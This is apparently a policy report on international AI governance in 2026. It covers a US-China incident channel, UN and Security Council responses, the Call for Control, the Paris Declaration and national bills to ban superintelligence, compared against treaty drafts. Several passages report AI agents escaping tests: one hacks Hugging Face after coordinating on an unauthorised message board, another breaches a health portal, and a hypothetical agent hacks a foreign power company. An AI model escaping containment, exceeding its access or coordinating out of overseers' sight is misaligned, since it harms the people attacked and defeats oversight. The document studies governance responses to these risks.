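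At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on communication and crisis prevention between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The report mentions no similar document for AI.

Governments can write binding rules on incidents when they want to. A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. A similar agreement on AI could require a warning within, for example, six hours whenever a model escaped from a test and reached a computer in the other country, which would give each side a duty it could hold the other to.

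### Talks since September

In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that US and Chinese officials were discussing whether cooperation on AI could be one of the results of Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen in November.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). That goes further than exchanging warnings and is the closest the two governments have come to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which safety institutes would examine models during training. But agreeing to stop work on a model that fails a test would be much harder than discussing how to test it.

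Bessent also said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Those details will determine whether the channel is useful. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. A quick warning could stop China from mistaking the accident for an attack, which would help even without any limit on AI. But the warning would also reveal to China how capable the model was and perhaps how it got in, so American officials would be tempted to wait.

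Governments might not know about an incident until a company reports it, which limits how quickly they can alert each other through a shared channel. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, and nobody told the Australian government until September, Information Age reported.

China has also sometimes refused to use such channels when relations were bad. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

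The Shenzhen meeting took place alongside a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include both countries. Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired its preparatory meetings, announced an "important consensus" on AI. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reported that members were focusing on safe deployment and responsible use. APEC works through voluntary commitments, so the consensus is not legally binding.

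### How far the arrangement is from a prohibition

The table compares the September arrangement with the two drafts that would ban large training runs.

| | September 2026 arrangement | Compute cap treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | None | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval needed above 10²² |
| What states report | Serious incidents, with no published definition | Large concentrations of advanced chips | Chip clusters, and mid-sized training runs in advance |
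| Outside checks | None announced | None until the parties agree on an agency | Continuous monitoring and short-notice inspections |
| Response to a breach | None announced | Negotiation or other peaceful means | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, force |

If a Chinese company trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, it would use 100 times the compute allowed by either draft. Under the September arrangement, China would not have to disclose the training run unless something went wrong.

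MIRI's gradual route to a ban begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The September arrangement contains no such promise. The new channel could eventually carry the notices of large training runs that MIRI proposes as a later step. Unlike incident reports, which arrive after a model exists, those notices would be sent before training, giving the other side time to object.

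Even so, supporters of a treaty have some reason for hope. Both governments now accept that an accident with one country's AI could endanger the other, and their officials have a regular reason to meet. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow. A channel between two governments also creates no international authority, so the Trump administration can use it while continuing to reject global governance.

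The Cold War comparison is only partly encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and both governments had said they wanted one. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly asked for a limit on training AI.

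## How the UN Secretary-General and UN bodies responded

António Guterres has been asking governments to control AI since 2017, and Miotti and Wasil cite him in support of their compute cap treaty. He appears never to have commented publicly on any of the five treaty proposals.

Guterres's silence on the draft AI treaties is weak evidence that he dislikes them. A Secretary-General serves 193 member states and seldom endorses a campaign group's text while those states disagree. Guterres has also backed a treaty on autonomous weapons for years without adopting any group's draft.

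Guterres came closest to discussing a specific outside proposal on 16 September 2026, four days after Dario Amodei's essay urging AI developers to slow down. He told a press conference that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. The Indian Awaaz's *UN chief António Guterres urges global cooperation on AI safety* (2026) links his remarks to Amodei's proposal. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as adding that if governments believe AI development should slow when the risks become too great, "we need more than good intentions".

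MIRI makes much the same case against a pause by the United States alone. But Guterres didn't say that the risks were already too great, or that a treaty was the remedy.

### What Guterres asked governments to do

The table lists his main requests on AI since 2023. Only one of them is clearly for a treaty.

| Date | Request | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 2023 | A UN body for AI, perhaps modelled on the IAEA | For states to decide |
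| July 2023 | A ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that act without human control | Binding treaty |
| September 2025 | "Coherent global regulatory frameworks" for AI | Not specified |
| July 2026 | A pledge on testing AI products for safety to children | Pledge |
| September to November 2026 | A multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | Not specified |

Guterres doesn't seem to have specified what form he wants a "multilateral framework" to take. It could be a treaty, as a framework convention is, but it could just as well be a declaration or a shared set of tests.

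### Why he wanted a treaty for weapons

Guterres called autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" in 2018. In July 2023 he set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty on them, and that October he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly asked states to meet it. He repeated the request to the Security Council in September 2025, as Mishra reported in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*.

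The Secretary-General argues mainly that a human should make any decision to kill and that commanders shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by blaming an algorithm. He has also warned that armed groups, as well as states, can now get AI that helps them select targets.

Opening a UN meeting on civilian AI in Geneva in July 2026, the Secretary-General told delegates that the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. "My main concern is with lethal autonomous weapon systems," he said, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

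That explains Guterres's priorities, but he doesn't appear to have explained publicly why he hasn't also asked for a treaty on frontier AI. One likely reason is that the weapons campaign was already well under way. States had been discussing the subject since 2014 and about half wanted binding rules, so he could support a demand governments were already making. The call by mostly European leaders for binding safety measures on advanced AI came only in September 2026.

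Existing law probably mattered too. The laws of war already require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a weapons treaty could specify how that rule applies to machines. No comparable body of law covers how much computing power a company may use to train a model.

American opposition is a less convincing explanation, because the United States also opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons and Guterres kept calling for them.

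### The missed deadline

States will not meet the 2026 deadline. The 128 parties to the UN's convention on conventional weapons held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

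The parties instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The experts will write the substantive rules first, and states will then decide whether the text should be a binding protocol or a non-binding instrument.

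Switzerland called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to start negotiating immediately. The experts must now produce a text by a set date, but no government has promised to be bound by that text.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one. These states could still negotiate a treaty without the others. Governments that wanted a full ban on landmines negotiated one in 1997 outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where autonomous weapons have also been discussed, and other governments did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. More than 160 states have joined the landmine ban at some point, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

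A treaty of that kind might help with autonomous weapons, because it would restrain its members and embarrass other countries. It would do much less to prevent superintelligence, because the countries most likely to stay out are also the most able to build it.

The weapons campaign couldn't get the word "negotiate" into the mandate, even with a narrow subject, twelve years of preparation, the support of about 100 states and a Secretary-General who called the issue his main concern. That outcome is discouraging for anyone who wants a cap on AI training.

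### The advisory body's view of an AI agency

Guterres was more open to an AI agency in 2023. That July, at the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, he welcomed calls for a new UN body and mentioned the IAEA as one possible model. He also stressed that only member states could create such a body.

In October 2023, the Secretary-General appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 and did not recommend creating an international AI agency or propose a treaty to limit frontier AI.

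The members left open the possibility of creating an agency later. They thought states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. They also acknowledged that AI develops so fast that governments may respond too late if they wait for a threat to appear. The report gives no test for when the risks would be serious and concentrated enough to justify an agency.

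Supporters of a treaty could argue that the advisory body's condition for a new institution has since been met. By September 2026 Guterres was listing "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats to the world, along with the climate crisis and inequality. But the advisory body had left the decision to member states, and they have not opened talks on an institution.

The more modest recommendations in "Governing AI for Humanity", the September 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and an exchange on technical standards. Later that month, world leaders agreed to set up the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding instrument.

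### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States cast one of the two votes against.

The panel summarises existing research in an annual report and can write shorter briefs on particular subjects. The Assembly's resolution requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can't recommend a treaty or endorse a draft. It has no power to inspect a laboratory or make a company hand over data, and military AI is outside its remit.

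The panel could still help negotiators a good deal. It is free to assess, for example, whether training compute is a good measure of danger or which verification methods work. The UN's climate panel operates under a similar rule, and its first report, in 1990, helped persuade governments to negotiate the climate convention they signed two years later.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss civilian AI. Its chairs write a summary, but the meeting cannot adopt binding rules. Klare (2025) notes in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that its launch in New York in September 2025 left out the military uses that the Security Council had debated a day earlier. The first full session was in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027.

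Excluding military AI probably made both bodies easier to create, but it would complicate any talks on frontier models. A model trained to write software can also help an army break into a power grid. If the Dialogue discussed a limit on training, it would have to leave out military laboratories, the same gap Huang's proposed organisation would have.

In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, "either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. It also found that AI was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. The words "on its own" matter most for the treaty drafts because they mean that a UN scientific body now sees a real possibility that AI could cause harm without anyone misusing it.

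A brief that the panel published in September gives an example from July. According to the Center on International Cooperation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

The incident is strong evidence that developers can lose control of agents for days at a time, but weaker evidence for the scenario MIRI fears, in which people never regain control. The panel's warning does not imply that training should be banned, since better containment or stricter testing might also have prevented the attack.

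### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, France convened a Security Council meeting on AI and international security as Council president, with its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, in the chair. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Britain had organised the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held another in September 2025.

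France had to show that AI fell within the Security Council's mandate, because the UN Charter makes the Council responsible for international peace and security, not for technology in general. France argued that AI gives more people access to knowledge of cyber attacks and of biological and chemical weapons. If the Council accepted that argument, it could in principle impose duties on every state, as it did in 2004 to keep such weapons from terrorists.

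Guterres was not on the list of four briefers that a French official gave the day before, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what the four asked for:

- Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
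- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments.
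- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, suggested making developers share full records of what their agents do. He also favoured more open-source AI.

Bengio criticized the companies more than any other speaker did. He told the Council that their race was "the product of choices" and that they could choose to slow down, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). He also called for governments to license frontier AI. He was presumably giving his own view, because the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. The CIGI plan would also require licences for riskier systems, and Bengio had signed the 2023 open letter calling for an AI treaty.

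Amodei's example would be easier to agree on than a training cap, but it would add little on its own because the Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development of biological weapons, with or without AI, since 1975. The convention has no inspectors, so his request for verification is the more useful half of the proposal.

Delangue disagreed with the other speakers about tone. He warned against fear-based narratives and argued that science-fiction imagery and humanlike descriptions of AI should not drive decisions about it. He saw the biggest danger as an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. A treaty like the MIRI draft might worsen part of that imbalance, because it would let two governments decide what everyone else may train. Delangue's company also depends on open models, which such a treaty would restrict.

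The governments disagreed more sharply than the briefers. Barrot compared AI with atomic energy and wanted states to write common rules through the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the companies were right to say they could not prevent a disaster by themselves. He said Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it led the G20 the following year, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Liberia's ambassador warned that hesitation now could lead to catastrophe later.

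According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia accepted that humans must control AI but wanted each state to decide how. Russia also wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. The United States rejected new global governance, and China defended every country's right to choose its own AI.

The meeting was a briefing, and the Council appears to have adopted no resolution or statement. A binding resolution would have needed the consent of the United States and Russia, and neither wanted international limits. No speaker is reported to have mentioned a draft treaty.

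An informal group of Security Council experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Such a group can brief diplomats and keep the subject on the agenda, but it can't impose binding rules.

### A framework within a year

In his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, Guterres urged world leaders to regulate AI, as Slodkowski reported in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he asked states to develop his framework on AI risk within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

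The Secretary-General gave the Security Council more detail the next day. He said states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying the risks, and the safeguards needed for those risks. He also called for credible, independent oversight to support the framework and for the companies that build the systems to be held accountable. In the same speech he asked for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), so he probably chose a vaguer word for frontier AI deliberately.

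Of the five proposals, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty is the most similar to Guterres's framework. Both rely on shared evaluations, but the treaty would require its members to pause a model that failed, and Guterres has mentioned no such duty. The resemblance doesn't mean he took up the proposal, since many people have proposed common tests and nothing connects his framework to the treaty.

The Barbados summit also showed what many governments would want in exchange. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but also proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries with few of their own. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor any pool large enough to be useful, and the countries sharing it would need permission to train even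 a mid-sized model.

Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, so he won't be in office to argue for the framework. His successor will have about eleven months to meet the deadline, and the May 2027 session of the Global Dialogue is the obvious place to start. Since the Dialogue can't adopt a treaty, states that wanted a binding one would have to begin separate negotiations. The General Assembly could start them by a vote, which neither the United States nor China could veto. It started negotiations on the treaty banning nuclear weapons this way, but all nine countries with nuclear weapons stayed out of them.

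## What other governments and parliaments took up

No government appears to have asked the General Assembly for a vote of that kind on frontier AI. But during 2026 leaders outside Washington and Beijing signed two joint statements on advanced AI, Singapore floated a framework convention, and lawmakers in Britain, Canada and the United States backed an international ban on superintelligence. Campaigners could easily count all of this as support for their treaties, but official uptake needs a traceable link, which can take several forms. From weakest to strongest:

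- An official asks campaigners for a proposal, cites one or signs it.
- A legislator puts the proposal to a parliament as a motion or bill.
- A government endorses it.
- States negotiate over a text that uses it.

Similar ideas in two texts don't prove a link between them. The MIRI draft and a British bill written by the campaign group ControlAI both provide for "challenge inspections", for example, but Scher and colleagues took the mechanism from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and ControlAI could have done the same. A named source, a shared author, or wording too unusual to be a coincidence would be better evidence.

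### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, the day before Trump and Guterres addressed the General Assembly, Norway and Finland led a group of governments in publishing a short joint statement. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full text and lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Some published counts are slightly higher, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European, and the others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

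The leaders called on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. But a company can't make testing mandatory for its rivals the way a legislature can, and none of the signatories promised to pass a law. The request adds little in the EU, where the AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them.

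The leaders wanted governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has the expertise to evaluate models. Governments could do all of this without a treaty.

The request to UN members comes closest to the treaty drafts. The leaders asked them to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds". A government could explore this for years without agreeing to create an institution. The text also sets no limits for states to follow, so it is unclear what the institution would verify.

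A capability threshold also takes effect later than a compute threshold. The institution would call a meeting after a company discovered that its new model could, for example, shut down a power grid, while the MIRI draft's limits would apply before training began.

Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that the Call demands "binding international government oversight", which goes beyond the text. The word "binding" does not appear, and "mandatory" describes the tests, not the oversight. It is fair to say that the leaders want compulsory testing, which would need national laws. An institution that verified compliance would probably also need a treaty, as the IAEA did, but the leaders didn't ask for one.

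Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Britain, France and Japan signed a different statement seven weeks later, so their absence is only weak evidence that they opposed this one.

The Call names no draft treaty. Its institution resembles the commission in TAISC, the monitoring agency in the CIGI plan, the agency in the web version of the MIRI draft and the UN body that Guterres discussed in 2023. Because it resembles all four, the resemblance doesn't show which of them, if any, the leaders used.

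Campaigners welcomed the Call but wanted more. Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, demanded in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that every country license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous work and shut unsafe companies out of its market. A country could adopt all four measures without waiting for a treaty.

### Singapore's framework convention

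Five days after Singapore signed the Call, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went a little further and told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar's headline calls this a proposal, but Balakrishnan offered no text or timetable and did not ask to open negotiations.

The name copies that of the UN climate convention, and the speech gives some idea of what such a treaty might contain. Balakrishnan wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He suggested an institution to set technical standards, and mentioned the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the world's telecoms networks. He also wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, not only those with the best models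 or the most money, which would be hard to reconcile with an Executive Council of the United States and China.

Balakrishnan rejected the main idea behind the prohibition drafts. "It is too late to call for a halt," he said, because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the financial incentives for companies that already have frontier models. These are good reasons to expect a halt to be difficult, but they don't show that it is too late, since a halt could still prevent more powerful models. He also compared safeguards to the brakes on a fast car, though that comparison doesn't rule out a halt.

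Singapore would be a plausible host for negotiations. Its diplomats presided over the last stage of the Law of the Sea talks, which ended in 1982, and over the talks that led to the 2023 high seas treaty. It also has reasonably good relations with Washington and Beijing.

Nothing in the reported speech connects the idea to the CIGI plan, which had proposed a framework convention two years earlier, or to the legal work of Villalobos and Maas. Diplomats know the climate convention well and could easily have applied the model to AI themselves. The speech therefore shows that one government is interested in this type of treaty, but it isn't evidence that the government has taken up anyone's draft.

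Garekar also reports that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye stressed in his UN speech the need for a common international legal framework for AI. Türkiye's foreign minister had signed the Call that week. The word "legal" suggests binding rules, which is more than the Call contains. But a legal framework could cover anything from copyright to superintelligence, so a treaty drafter can learn very little from the phrase.

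### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers are not on the list.

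The signatories' main commitments include building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format so that others can compare them. The risks they have in mind include cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control.

They also accepted that everyone who develops or uses AI is responsible according to their role. Developers would comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and the United States did not sign. If the American government sets no standard, the promise adds little to what those companies already have to do at home.

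In Paris, developers committed to build fail-safe mechanisms that can stop a model, "including during training and internal use". This covers an earlier stage of development than the Council of Europe's convention, which mostly exempts research. But the Paris text lets developers decide when to use the mechanisms, whereas the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give that decision to safety institutes.

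The last commitment covers early warnings. Governments and companies would share information about serious incidents and work towards classifying them in the same way, which would address one of the gaps in the arrangement between the United States and China. Governments also promised secure channels for whistleblowers, a subject that the Council of Europe's negotiators had dropped. The signatories recognised only the value of "exploring whether" a permanent mechanism for cooperation would help. The declaration doesn't repeat the Call's suggestion of a new international institution.

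The Dutch government publishes the text as a "diplomatic statement", and it is clearly non-binding. It has no ratification procedure, and private companies can't become parties to an ordinary treaty.

The declaration does show that officials used the Call for Control. It lists the Call among the efforts that prepared the way for it, along with earlier commitments by companies and the Security Council's September meeting. Five of the nine governments had signed the Call. The declaration doesn't mention any of the five treaty proposals.

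### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain had refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, junior minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance. The declaration of November 2026 is more specific about testing and incidents, which may have helped change Britain's position, though Britain also had a new prime minister by then.

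Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the country to lead on AI safety. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham told his party's conference that he would put AI "centre stage" and then develop a "new global code", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Stanciuc says he aims to broker a global AI agreement. A code is normally non-binding, and Burnham doesn't seem to have said that he wants a treaty.

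One advantage of the G20 over the meetings that produced the Call and the Paris Declaration is that the United States and China are both members. The G20 has also taken up outside texts before. In 2019 it adopted AI principles drawn from those the OECD had published only weeks earlier. But the G20 works by consensus, so the Trump administration could block a code it considered a step towards global governance.

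### The British bill and the government's answers

The best evidence of official uptake comes from the British Parliament, where Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that ControlAI drew up the bill. ControlAI says the same in its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, adding that a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, helped draft it and that it is a first step towards an international agreement.

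In ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft, clause 32 says that the government "must seek to secure" an agreement to prohibit superintelligence worldwide. The agreement should:

- ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence by all parties
- monitor and restrict what ControlAI calls precursors, such as computing power, hacking ability and AI that carries out AI research
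- include verification, inspection and enforcement
- let other states join later
- allow measures to persuade non-parties to join

A British court could probably decide whether a minister had tried to secure such an agreement, but it would struggle to judge whether the minister had tried hard enough. The draft therefore relies on Parliament to press the government. Clause 33 requires the government to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting with other countries every six months. Clause 35 requires an annual report, and the first must set out the government's negotiating objectives and assess where it could pursue them. Britain would then have to put its position on a treaty in writing, and no government has yet published such a position.

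Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, co-wrote the compute cap treaty, one of the five proposals. But unlike the treaty, the bill sets no limit in FLOP and only tells ministers to monitor computing power. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. That definition is easier to meet than MIRI's, which requires the ability to destroy humanity. A hacking system that the police could not stop might qualify without being smarter than people in most respects. The bill's introduction shows that ControlAI can get its work before Parliament, but it does not amount to uptake of the compute cap treaty.

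In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel concedes that the bill may not deliver an international agreement on its own, but argues that it would force the government to confront the threat. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. MPs set the second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November.

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham on 11 September to support the bill and ask him to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government had already said the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government left open narrower measures on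 national security.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, Breese reports. He said the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those that copy other material usually risk a lawsuit from its owners rather than a criminal charge.

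Copyright would also do little about British researchers who design a model in London and train it in an American data centre. ControlAI's draft might well cover them, because it applies when a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place in Britain. If Narayan is right that Britain could not build superintelligence anyway, the country would give up very little by joining a treaty against it, so his argument supports seeking a treaty more than avoiding one.

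### Questions to British ministers

British ministers have also faced questions about an international ban. On 8 January 2026, a member of the House of Lords urged the government to champion an agreement to prohibit superintelligence, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans ministers had to propose an international moratorium. He thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Westminster Brief, which also republishes debates.

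Hunt pointed out that rivals had agreed to reduce their nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He also repeated an example from another peer, Baroness Harding. In the 1980s, a British committee under Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos, when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. The example is a good answer to the objection that rules on superintelligence come too early, but it is less useful as a guide to getting a treaty, because Britain could adopt the embryo limit by itself and had no military rival trying to break it.

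Other peers doubted that a moratorium would work. One had consulted colleagues at the AI Security Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce it. Another thought it desirable but impossible while Trump was president. A third worried about a one-sided moratorium that would restrict Britain while North Korea carried on. That objection would apply to an international agreement only if North Korea refused to join.

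The minister did not commit to a moratorium and instead spoke about the AI Security Institute, existing regulators and cooperation with other countries. The government believed the best protection was to be a world leader in developing and deploying AI. In *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, Hersey (2026) interprets this response as a dismissal of Hunt's request.

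The answer had hardly changed by September, despite the new prime minister and several serious incidents. Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, signed the letter to Burnham and on the same day asked what discussions Britain was having with other governments about international regulation of superintelligence. The Foreign Office's reply, given by Lord Wood in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), again mentions the AI Security Institute and the international network of testing bodies that Britain chairs. Lord Wood did not mention a treaty or say whether any discussions about one had taken place.

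These answers show that campaigners can get a minister to respond to the general idea of a ban, but not that the Foreign Office has studied a particular draft.

### Members of Congress and the MIRI draft

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that members of both houses of Congress asked for concrete proposals. These requests are the weakest form of uptake, and they came before the draft existed. MIRI does not name the members or report what they did with the text.

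Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), but had not yet released the full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). They unveiled the bill on 23 September (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026), the day the Security Council met on AI.

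According to Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordination among allies, and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. This policy is looser than clause 32 of ControlAI's draft, which lists what an agreement should contain. It would also be hard to enforce because the president conducts treaty negotiations under the US Constitution, so Trump could let the law stand without negotiating any agreement.

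Part of the summary's definition of superintelligence closely resembles the MIRI draft's. Sanders and Casar refer to AI that can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", while Scher and colleagues refer to AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The similar wording and MIRI's account of requests from Congress make it quite plausible that somebody working on the bill had read the draft. But they don't prove it, because the summary cites no source and campaigners often describe the danger in these terms.

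The two texts also differ in important ways. Sanders and Casar would additionally ban AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the compute cap treaty and might cover systems already on sale. They would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Their summary contains no compute threshold, which is the main mechanism in the MIRI draft. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

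### The Canadian campaign

Canadian lawmakers have signed a call for negotiations. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, from a June 2026 campaign, says that Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The page names nine MPs and four senators, including Liberals, Conservatives and two former environment ministers, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs, so the statement has more than 13 supporters.

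ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months. It also testified before four parliamentary committees, three of which accepted its written submissions as evidence. Committees hear from many organisations, so this shows that ControlAI had access to lawmakers, not that they agreed with it. The signatures are better evidence of agreement, because each lawmaker who signed chose to support a specific request.

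The statement names no draft treaty and leaves the terms of the ban to negotiators. The Canadian government has not adopted the goal of a ban either. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control, and Canada signed the Paris Declaration, but neither text would prohibit anything. So Canada's position is much closer to Britain's than to that of the lawmakers who want a ban.

### The red lines deadline

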